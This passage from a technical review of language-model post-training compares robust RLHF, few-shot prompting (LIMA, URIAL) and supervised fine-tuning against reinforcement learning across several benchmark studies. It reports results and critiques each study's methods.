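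Broad RLHF is harder than the summarisation results suggest, because a developer who wants to train on every kind of request needs a reward model that is reliable on all of them. Kirk and colleagues trained the language model only on Reddit posts, the kind of text their reward model had been trained on.

### Training for a less favourable mixture

One remedy is to prepare the model during training for a change in the data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, gave more weight to the examples that a model handles worst. A parameter, ρ, limits how much weight can move. In a batch of ten examples, each normally has 10% of the weight. With ρ at 0.2, the method moves 20% of the total from the two easiest examples to the hardest, which then has 30%. The researchers applied this method to the reward model, PPO and DPO.

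The gains were modest. The reward models were based on Google's Gemma-2B and tested on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. With ρ at 0.2, average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9%, an increase within the margin of error. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Preparing for larger changes by raising ρ to 0.4 reduced average accuracy to 61.0%.

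For the language model, robust PPO with ρ at 0.1 raised scores on two unfamiliar datasets from 66.9 to 68.1 and from 59.9 to 61.6, without lowering the score on familiar data. Robust DPO raised the score on one of these datasets by up to 3.3 points. The method only reweights examples already in the dataset, so it can give more weight to a few news articles among many Reddit posts, but it cannot compensate if there are no news articles.

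### What the 2026 bound assumes

Mathematical guarantees for RLHF are still far from covering these experiments. The bound by Li and colleagues, of order n^(−1/2) for n training prompts, limits how far the trained model's expected result can fall below the best possible one on new prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

The features in its linear reward are numbers that describe a prompt and its answer. The feature-coverage condition requires that some combination of the differences in these features among answers to the training prompts almost reproduce the features of any new prompt and answer, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Suppose one feature records whether a summary names the source of a quotation. If this feature never varies among summaries of Reddit posts but matters for news, Reddit data does not satisfy the condition for news, however many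 posts there are.

Several other assumptions are unrealistic for language models. The theory takes the true reward as given, which leaves out the reward model and its errors. It also assumes a prompt has no more possible answers than there are features, whereas a language model can write vastly more.

To keep the n^(−1/2) rate, the guarantee also requires long training, with n² steps if each step processes all the prompts, or n⁴ if each processes one prompt chosen at random. For the roughly 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, that would be about a billion steps in the first case and nearly 10¹⁸ in the second. These counts come from the proof, and training may work well with far fewer steps. Li and colleagues checked the predicted rates in simulations with 24 and 32 features, not with a language model.

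## LIMA and URIAL: replacing RLHF with a few examples

Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT on better data could nearly match preference training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made a broader claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough to turn a base model into a useful assistant.

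### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They took 750 pairs from websites such as the question-and-answer forum Stack Exchange, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing instruction dataset. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. OpenAI had trained both text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 with RLHF.

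These systems had different base models, so LIMA's success against text-davinci-003 may be due as much to LLaMA's pretraining as to the 1,000 examples. LIMA also beat a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, the only competitor built on the same base model. This is good evidence that careful selection can matter more than quantity in SFT, but the study never compared SFT with RLHF on the same base model.

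LIMA also handled some unfamiliar requests. On 20 prompts unlike anything in its fine-tuning data, the researchers rated 45% of its answers excellent and 20% failures, not far from the 50% and 12% in a sample of 50 ordinary test prompts. It did worse at refusing harmful requests, which only 13 training examples covered, and responded safely to six of ten prompts with malicious intent.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in six of ten live conversations the model failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Adding 30 longer dialogues to the training data cut the failures from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. Zhou and colleagues argued that 30 dialogues could hardly have taught the model to converse, so it must have learned to do so in pretraining.

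### A prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, also left out the training. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request to a base model. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with answers. One is about renewable energy, another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the third is a refusal that suggests other ways to deal with the theft.

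GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers to 1,000 test prompts on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores.

| Base model | Simple prompt without examples | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | n/a | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

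Each row compares versions of the same base model, which avoids the main weakness of the LIMA comparison. But the scores also measured clarity and engagement, and the researchers had written their three examples to demonstrate these qualities. They acknowledged that training might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

Lin and colleagues also borrowed from models already trained on human feedback when they designed URIAL. They noticed that people liked the structured, polite answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and wrote their examples in a similar style. They adapted their description of the assistant from the one for Llama-2-chat, Meta's RLHF model. URIAL shows that a prompt can reproduce much of this style with little effort, but developers may have needed human feedback to find out which style people wanted.

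### Comparing two models token by token

Lin and colleagues also measured how post-training changes a model's choice of words:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. At each position, the researchers give the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point.
3. They check how highly the base model ranks the token that the tuned model chose next.

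The RLHF version of Llama-2-7B chose the base model's top-ranked next token 77.7% of the time, and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models differed most on words that set the tone, organise the answer or introduce a warning, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". They mostly agreed on words that carried facts. They differed more at the start of an answer than later.

This procedure makes the models look more alike than they are in practice, because the base model always continues the tuned model's text rather than a poor start of its own. Even then, about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer would differ from the base model's first choice, and one different token can change everything after it. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95%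 of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

### Following instructions without learning to

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the change was simple by writing three rules that adjust a base model's token probabilities. The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage repeated tokens, and raise or lower the probability of 15 specific words at every step. An automatic judge compared the answers with those from the same base model, Llama-2-7B, after instruction tuning on the LIMA data. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons by itself and 24.4% with the rules, where 50% would mean the two models were equal.

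Two earlier experiments in the same study had suggested that simple changes might be enough. The researchers had fine-tuned models on LIMA's answers without the instructions, and on collections of a single kind of text. The table shows how often each model beat an instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
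| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |

Training on answers alone never pairs an instruction with its answer, so the models must have learned that connection in pretraining. Before instruction tuning, Llama-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer to a different instruction about 80% of the time, slightly more often than it did afterwards. OLMo-7B is a useful check because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining.

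A model trained only to write poems could explain in ordinary prose how US states got their names. A model trained on mathematics problems also gave general answers, although it often ended them with four hash signs and a number, the format of its training data. The model trained on chess was the exception and produced chess games in reply to almost anything.

These results are strong evidence that a base model needs very little training to start following many kinds of instruction. However, the narrowly trained models usually gave worse answers than a model tuned on about 1,000 general examples, with win rates between 10% and 30% against it.

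### Longer conversations

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10.

| Base model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Tuned version, first answer | Tuned version, second answer |
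|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On the first question, URIAL did better than the tuned version for Llama-2-70B, one of the models Lin and colleagues had used, but not for the stronger Llama-3-70B and GPT-4. On the follow-up question it did worse for all three, by a wide margin for the two stronger models.

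The follow-up scores were low partly because URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. SFT improved follow-up answers even when the training examples were single exchanges, and with 4,000 examples Mistral-7B came close to its developer's tuned version. Adding more single exchanges to the prompt, however, lowered the follow-up score, eventually below that of the base model with no examples.

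Here training generalised to a new situation but prompting did not. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite for new facts. The training was SFT, so the result is not evidence for RLHF in particular.

The content of the examples mattered too. With six examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first question. When the researchers paired each example question with the wrong answer, it scored 2.13. Min and colleagues had found that wrong labels did little harm in classification, but that finding does not extend to open-ended answers.

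The method of picking tokens from the model's probabilities also affected the results. With URIAL's settings, which always take the most likely token and penalise repetition, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them. Under some other settings, the base model's score fell sharply, while the tuned model's hardly changed. Post-training had made good answers more reliable, which a test under one favourable setting would not show.

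### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people, such as university entrance tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

Each prompt contained several questions with explanations and answers, followed by the question to be answered. The examples showed the base model what to do and how to set out its reasoning, and the final answer was a single letter. Because the examples supplied the format, the comparison is a reasonable test of whether RLHF added knowledge or problem-solving skill of the kind these exams require, and on average it added almost none.

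The exams do not measure how well either model responds to an ordinary request without examples, or the quality of its long answers. OpenAI did not make the same comparison on essay questions, because its way of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The average also combines gains on some exams with losses on others. RLHF aimed at helpful and safe behaviour did not improve the average score, but reinforcement learning aimed at exam questions still might. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a partly similar result, in which reinforcement learning left scores on six tests outside mathematics almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

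### Style without ability

Human judges can mistake a good style for a good answer, which weakens the evidence from preference tests such as LIMA's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned to give confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong.

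The study supports the idea that broad knowledge comes from pretraining, since using a larger base model helped much more than adding ChatGPT answers to the training data. Narrow training was more successful, as about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers modelled on one factual test greatly improved the score on it.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the hypothesis more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either the LIMA data or 1,000 worked solutions to GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o judged the LIMA version's answers better 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24%, so a study that relied on this judge would have picked the less accurate model.

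They also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling until all 7,500 were used. A thousand general examples are therefore not enough to get a base model's best performance in mathematics. This does not show that the training taught new mathematics, since more examples might simply make the model use its existing skill more reliably.

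Training can also improve how well a model uses its prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues gave models news items published after their pretraining and asked questions that needed one further step, such as naming the father of a singer in the story. The base model answered 34% correctly, and a version fine-tuned on other multi-step questions answered 71% correctly.

### Measuring superficiality

This disagreement arises partly because "superficial" is vague. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its final output layer alone. Such changes made a base model safer and less toxic, but it still scored below the fully tuned model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

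Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that knowledge could be present in a model without being accessible through that layer. They measure how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score:

complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

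The program can contain a prompt, fine-tuning data or new weights, all in compressed form. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers look for short programs that work, and the true minimum may be lower than the lengths they find. For the base model Olmo3-32B, they found a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, that reached 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the three base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

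Higher scores took far more information. The smaller SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach 58.4%, its best score as a base model. After post-training, it scored up to 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved its score.

By this measure, a base model can be close to a good score and still far from its best one, which helps reconcile LIMA with the results of Raghavendra and colleagues. But SmolLM3's post-training data included GSM8K training problems, which may explain part of the improvement. The post-training also combined several methods, so the experiment cannot isolate what human preferences contributed. Program length does not measure how hard a program was to find, either.

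### What a prompt leaves for RLHF to do

If three examples can make a base model answer a wide range of requests, RLHF cannot be the main source of that range. The argument for RLHF is then that it makes the answers better and more reliable. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version did much better, even when the base model was given examples in its prompt. However, OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions appeared in the RLHF data. Post-training also made GPT-4's confidence in its answers a poorer guide to whether they were correct.

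SFT could supply much of what prompting lacks, without RLHF. LIMA learned to hold a conversation from 30 dialogues, and Mistral-7B improved on follow-up questions without any preference data. None of these studies compared SFT and RLHF on the same base model with equally good data, so they do not show how much of the remaining advantage over prompting depends on human preferences.

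## The card game experiment: reinforcement learning against imitation

SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) are easiest to compare on a task with a definite right answer, because a program can score both the same way. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared them on a card game and on street navigation, starting from the same model and using about the same amount of computation. The title became a common summary of how the two methods differ, and several later studies tested whether it holds.

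The experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checked the answers and set the reward. It can therefore show whether RL generalises better than imitation, but not whether human preferences help. The comparisons of RLHF and SFT on Reddit posts and news articles address that question more directly.

### Two tasks with a changed rule

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them.

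Take a hand with an ace (worth 1), a 3, a king and a 6:

- **Training rule, king = 10:** 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24
- **New rule, king = 13:** (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24

To follow the rule in the prompt, the model has to find the second equation. If it has learned to treat every king as 10, it will give the first equation again, and the checker will reject that answer because there is no 10 in the hand.

In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets, one action at a time. The turning commands were compass directions such as "north" and "southwest" in training, but "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and an image version, in which the model saw a picture of the cards or the street.

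Chu and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT on expert answers or RL with PPO. In the card game, the checker gave 5 points for a correct equation, −1 for a valid equation with the wrong total, −2 for an equation using a number not in the hand and −3 for other illegal equations. It also reported wrong answers to the model, which could try again, up to five times per hand.

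### Results under the new rules

The card scores are the percentage of hands the model solved in at least one attempt. The navigation scores are the percentage of individual steps it got right.

| Test under the new rule | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
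| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL raised all four scores, while SFT lowered them. But RL's gains on cards were small, and the RL-trained model still failed on about 85% of hands. Most of the difference between the methods comes from the drop in scores after SFT.

The navigation scores measure the share of individual steps a model gets right, which is higher than the share of routes it completes. If errors were independent, a model that got 91.8% of steps right would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time, and one that got 45% right would do so about 0.03% of the time. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

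The SFT model may still have been able to find its way, despite scoring 1.3%. A route ended if the model failed twice at the same point, and the sample routes all begin with a turn. A model that kept answering "east" instead of "left" would therefore have failed at the start, even if east was the right direction.

The sample prompt for the new card rule is also inconsistent, since the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 in the task description but still count as 10 in the instructions for the answer format. This may be a slip in the published example. If the real prompts had the same fault, the test partly measured which of two conflicting statements the model followed.

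RL also helped more when the model had more attempts at each hand. With the same amount of computation, it raised the card score under the new rule by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.99 points with five and 5.99 points with ten. The main SFT data contained only correct first answers, so it had no examples of how to respond to a failure. Chu and colleagues tried adding mistakes and the checker's messages to the SFT data, but the score under the new rule still fell.

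### New images, and the need for SFT first

Chu and colleagues also ran tests that kept the rules the same but changed what the model saw. They trained models on cards from the black suits and tested them on the red ones. RL raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. For navigation, they trained models on routes in New York and tested them on a public benchmark with routes in nine cities. RL raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. The previous best score on the benchmark was 44.0%.

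The navigation benchmark has only 18 routes, so these percentages correspond to 3 routes before further training, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. RL's gain of 11 routes is hard to attribute to chance, but SFT's loss of one route could be chance.

RL also made the model better at recognising the cards, and SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggested that SFT had fitted the model mainly to the reasoning, which takes up more tokens than the names of the cards. However, the results for the image version of the game compare RL with a version of SFT that had failed at the original task. The researchers tried various learning rates and froze different parts of the model, but no run scored above 30% even under the training rule.

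RL in turn depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker could not extract an equation, so there was almost nothing to reward. Too much SFT was also a problem. When SFT had reduced a model to under 1% accuracy under the new navigation rule, RL could not restore its accuracy. Clay and colleagues found something similar with film quotations, where RL could strengthen only what the starting model sometimes produced.

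### Training prompts that never changed

Every SFT example in the card game stated the same rule, so the model could learn the task without using that part of the prompt. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explained the failure, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose the next move in Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". It solved 98% of puzzles with those commands and none when the prompt replaced them with numbers. When the prompt specified numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words, the model solved 93%. It could still do the puzzles, but its answers no longer depended on the list of commands in the prompt.

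The remedy was to replace the four commands with different random words in each training example. The model then solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar commands, though its score with the original ones fell to 91%. In the card game, Lin and colleagues varied the values of the face cards, for example by making them all worth 8, or by making them worth 7, 8 and 9. They also tried SFT on answers that included worked reasoning. The table shows the percentage of hands that Llama-3.1-8B solved.

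| Training | All face cards 10 | All 5 | All 7 | 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 72 | 6 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 93 | 86 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after a little SFT | 92 | 87 | 83 | 76 |

Varied prompts largely solved the problem when the face cards were worth 5 or 7. They hardly helped when the cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, the rule Chu and colleagues had used. That rule requires arithmetic with numbers larger than any in the training hands. Adding worked reasoning greatly improved performance under it. Qwen2.5-7B gave a similar result, with 7% for varied prompts, 89% for varied prompts with reasoning and 80% for RL.

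SFT can therefore handle the new rule, and with suitable data it did better than RL. But the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had already trained on the same game with RL, and they kept only its correct answers, so SFT was copying a method that RL had helped to produce. In one harder test, with five cards instead of four, RL kept its advantage for Llama, which solved 37% of hands after RL and 23% after the best SFT. For Qwen, SFT was ahead, by 29% to 22%. The researchers chose which saved version of each model to report by its average score on these same tests, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

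### Longer training on better reasoning

SFT can also seem to generalise worse than it does because training stopped too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned several base models on 20,480 mathematics problems. The answers came from the larger Qwen3-32B and included long reasoning in which it tried ideas, checked them and backtracked. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, little better elsewhere, and worse at following instructions. This matched earlier reports that SFT did not generalise.

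The researchers then continued training for eight passes. Many scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the base model. Repeating problems was more useful than seeing more problems once. With the same total number of examples processed, training on 2,500 problems eight times led to a score of 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.8% for training on 20,000 problems once.

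The content of the answers mattered at least as much. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores after eight passes through different datasets of about the same size.

| SFT data | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same answers, final steps only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
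| The same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much like the game Chu and colleagues used. Imitating good Countdown play improved the model's results in science and programming. Ren and colleagues think the model learned habits such as checking and backtracking, which are useful in many subjects. Some of the gain may be elicitation, since the base model had to answer without worked examples in its prompt. A correct human-written solution could still be a poor one to imitate if it left out steps.

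These results depended on the base model. With the same data and training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained little or got worse on every test, and mostly learned to write at length. The models trained on long reasoning also complied with harmful requests more often.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. However, the SFT model learned from a larger model's answers while the RL model learned only from its own, and the two runs used different amounts of computation. The comparison is evidence against a general rule that RL does better, but it is not evidence that SFT generally does better.

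### Leaving out the hardest examples

RL and SFT can learn from different examples even when they start with the same dataset. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, traced this to the way GRPO scores a group of answers to one prompt:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly the update favours or discourages an answer. Suppose the model gives eight answers, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. GRPO therefore learns almost nothing from problems that the model always or never solves, whereas SFT learns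 from all of them.

Lu and colleagues tested this idea on models that process images. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each training question eight times and sorted the questions into easy (all correct), medium (some correct) and hard (none correct). They then ran SFT separately on equal amounts of each. Training on hard photographs raised accuracy on similar photographs from 78.3% to 85.3% but cut accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects from 57.3% to 43.3%. Training on medium photographs raised both scores, to 85.5% and 58.7%.

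In the main comparison, the researchers trained on object recognition and on finding the object that a phrase describes. The average scores on four unfamiliar tests were:

| Training | Average on unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 57.6 |
| RL (GRPO) on everything | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 62.1 |

Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the object-recognition data. They produced larger updates than the others, which may be why so few of them had such a large effect. Some may also have had ambiguous or wrong labels, in which case the model learned noise from them.

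The results support the idea that a filter built into RL protects it from harmful examples, but they don't show that the filter explains the whole difference between RL and SFT. RL still beat SFT on medium examples in two of the four unfamiliar tests, and adding easy examples, which GRPO ignores, improved SFT. Chu and colleagues used PPO, which has no group average, although its estimate of the expected reward should have a similar effect. All their card hands had a solution, so bad labels probably didn't cause SFT's failure there.

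### As many answers as reinforcement learning uses

RL usually trains on many more answers than SFT does. If RL samples eight answers to each problem and SFT imitates one, RL has eight times as much text to learn from, even when both use the same problems. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* measured the effect of this difference by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and testing it on 12 sets of questions from other areas, including science, medicine, planning and everyday physics.

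RL raised the average on these 12 tests from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, the researchers took answers from two models, Qwen3-14B (a stronger model from a later series) and the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. They first used one correct answer per problem, then matched the total number of answers used in RL.

| Training | Answers in the SFT data | Average on 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | n/a | 33.8 |
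| RL | n/a | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL model and 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL model and 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

With enough answers, SFT caught up with RL, and the best mixture led by 0.6 points. That lead is about the size of the margin of error, which does not include variation between training runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the best mixture led by only 0.1 points. The two methods are best regarded as equal here.

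About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers used for imitation were wrong, but most of the wrong ones contained largely correct reasoning. Qwen3-32B rated the intermediate steps in a sample as correct or mostly correct 91% of the time. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with correct ones changed the average only slightly, from 43.7 to 43.4.

The number of different answers mattered more than the amount of training. Training several times on a smaller set of answers, with about the same computation, gave worse results. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition helped, but they compared repeated problems with a single pass over new ones, and used much longer answers.

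The researchers attribute this to a larger dataset including more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each answer and found 138 methods in all. A dataset with one answer per problem covered 101 of them, and a dataset with eight answers per problem covered 132. They also proved, for a very small transformer, that RL comes to use all correct methods equally while SFT favours the common ones. But in practice RL often makes answers less varied, as Kirk and colleagues found for summaries, so the proof is a weak guide to large models.

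The best data in this experiment again came from a model trained with RL. SFT on the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B reached only 36.7. The result shows that a model can learn by imitation what another model learned through RL, but RL was still needed to train the model being imitated.

### How much of the gain was answer format

Some scores in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* are too low to be measurements of knowledge. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice academic questions with up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1%.

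| Test | Base model | RL | SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 9.2 | 45.7 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro+ (a variant of MMLU-Pro) | 21.0 | 31.8 | 0.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 10.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 22.7 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| ARC (school science) | 42.1 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.1 | 76.1 | 77.5 |

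A model that had lost all its knowledge would still get about one answer in ten right by guessing. A score of 1% suggests that the scoring program usually could not find an answer in the model's output, perhaps because the model wrote its answer in an unexpected format or ran out of space before reaching it. This is an inference from the scores, not a finding of the study. The same model outscored the base model on GPQA-Diamond, which also makes a general loss of knowledge unlikely.

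Answer format probably inflated RL's gain as well. The base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, no better than guessing, so part of the rise to 45.7% after RL may come from the model giving answers that the program could read. The first four tests in the table account for almost nine-tenths of RL's total gain across the 12 tests. On five of the other eight, the score changed by a point or less after RL.

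Without the two MMLU-Pro tests, the base model averages 37.5 and RL 44.7 on the remaining ten, so RL's gain falls from 10 points to about 7. Even with only one answer per problem, the best SFT model averages 44.5, which reduces RL's lead over it from 3.7 points to 0.2.

This also weakens the explanation based on rare methods, because the researchers used MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ to show that models trained on more answers used these methods more often and more successfully. In one comparison on MMLU-Pro, adding rare methods to the training data raised the model's uses of them from 455 to 550, and its uses of them in correct answers from 40 to 108. The second number could have risen proportionally more because the model reasoned better, or because the program could read more of its answers.

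Learning to present answers clearly helps users find them, but it is elicitation and should not count as the transfer of mathematical reasoning to law or biology. A fairer test would report how many answers the program failed to read, or have a person or another model extract the answers.

### What belongs to the algorithm

Much of the failure that Chu and colleagues attributed to SFT came from its training data. Their model imitated answers without reasoning, and its prompts always stated the same rule. Later experiments kept the same training objective and made SFT generalise better by changing the data in any of four ways: varying the prompts, including worked reasoning, giving more answers per problem, or removing very hard examples.

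RL supplies several of these things automatically. The model samples many answers to each problem in its own style, and learns most from problems within its reach. A developer can build an SFT dataset with the same properties, but has to know which of them matter and find a model that can write the answers. Lin and colleagues used an RL-trained model to write them, as did *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* for its best results. So in practice part of the advantage comes from RL, even when imitation can reproduce it afterwards.

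The original text experiment is still the best evidence for a difference between RL and SFT that the data does not explain. Both methods trained the model on a single rule with the same short form of answer, but only SFT made it worse at applying another rule. RL may disturb the model's other abilities less because it strengthens answers the model already gives, while SFT pushes it towards particular answers whether or not it would have given them. RLHF also strengthens existing answers, so it could share this advantage, but human preferences would not be the cause.

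## Why reinforcement learning disturbs a model less

A model that learns chemistry but forgets how to write code has not become more general. Developers usually want a model to gain new skills without losing old ones, so they have to measure both the gain on the new task and the loss on everything else. Researchers call a severe loss catastrophic forgetting. A model can avoid it without generalising, if it keeps its old abilities but learns nothing beyond the task it trained on. The two are easy to confuse when comparing methods. In the card game experiment, for example, most of the gap between RL and SFT under the new rules arose because SFT lowered the score.

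### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget after reinforcement learning (RL) and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge and programming. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. RL used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. SFT trained the models to imitate successful attempts by other models, such as DeepSeek R1's answers in mathematics.

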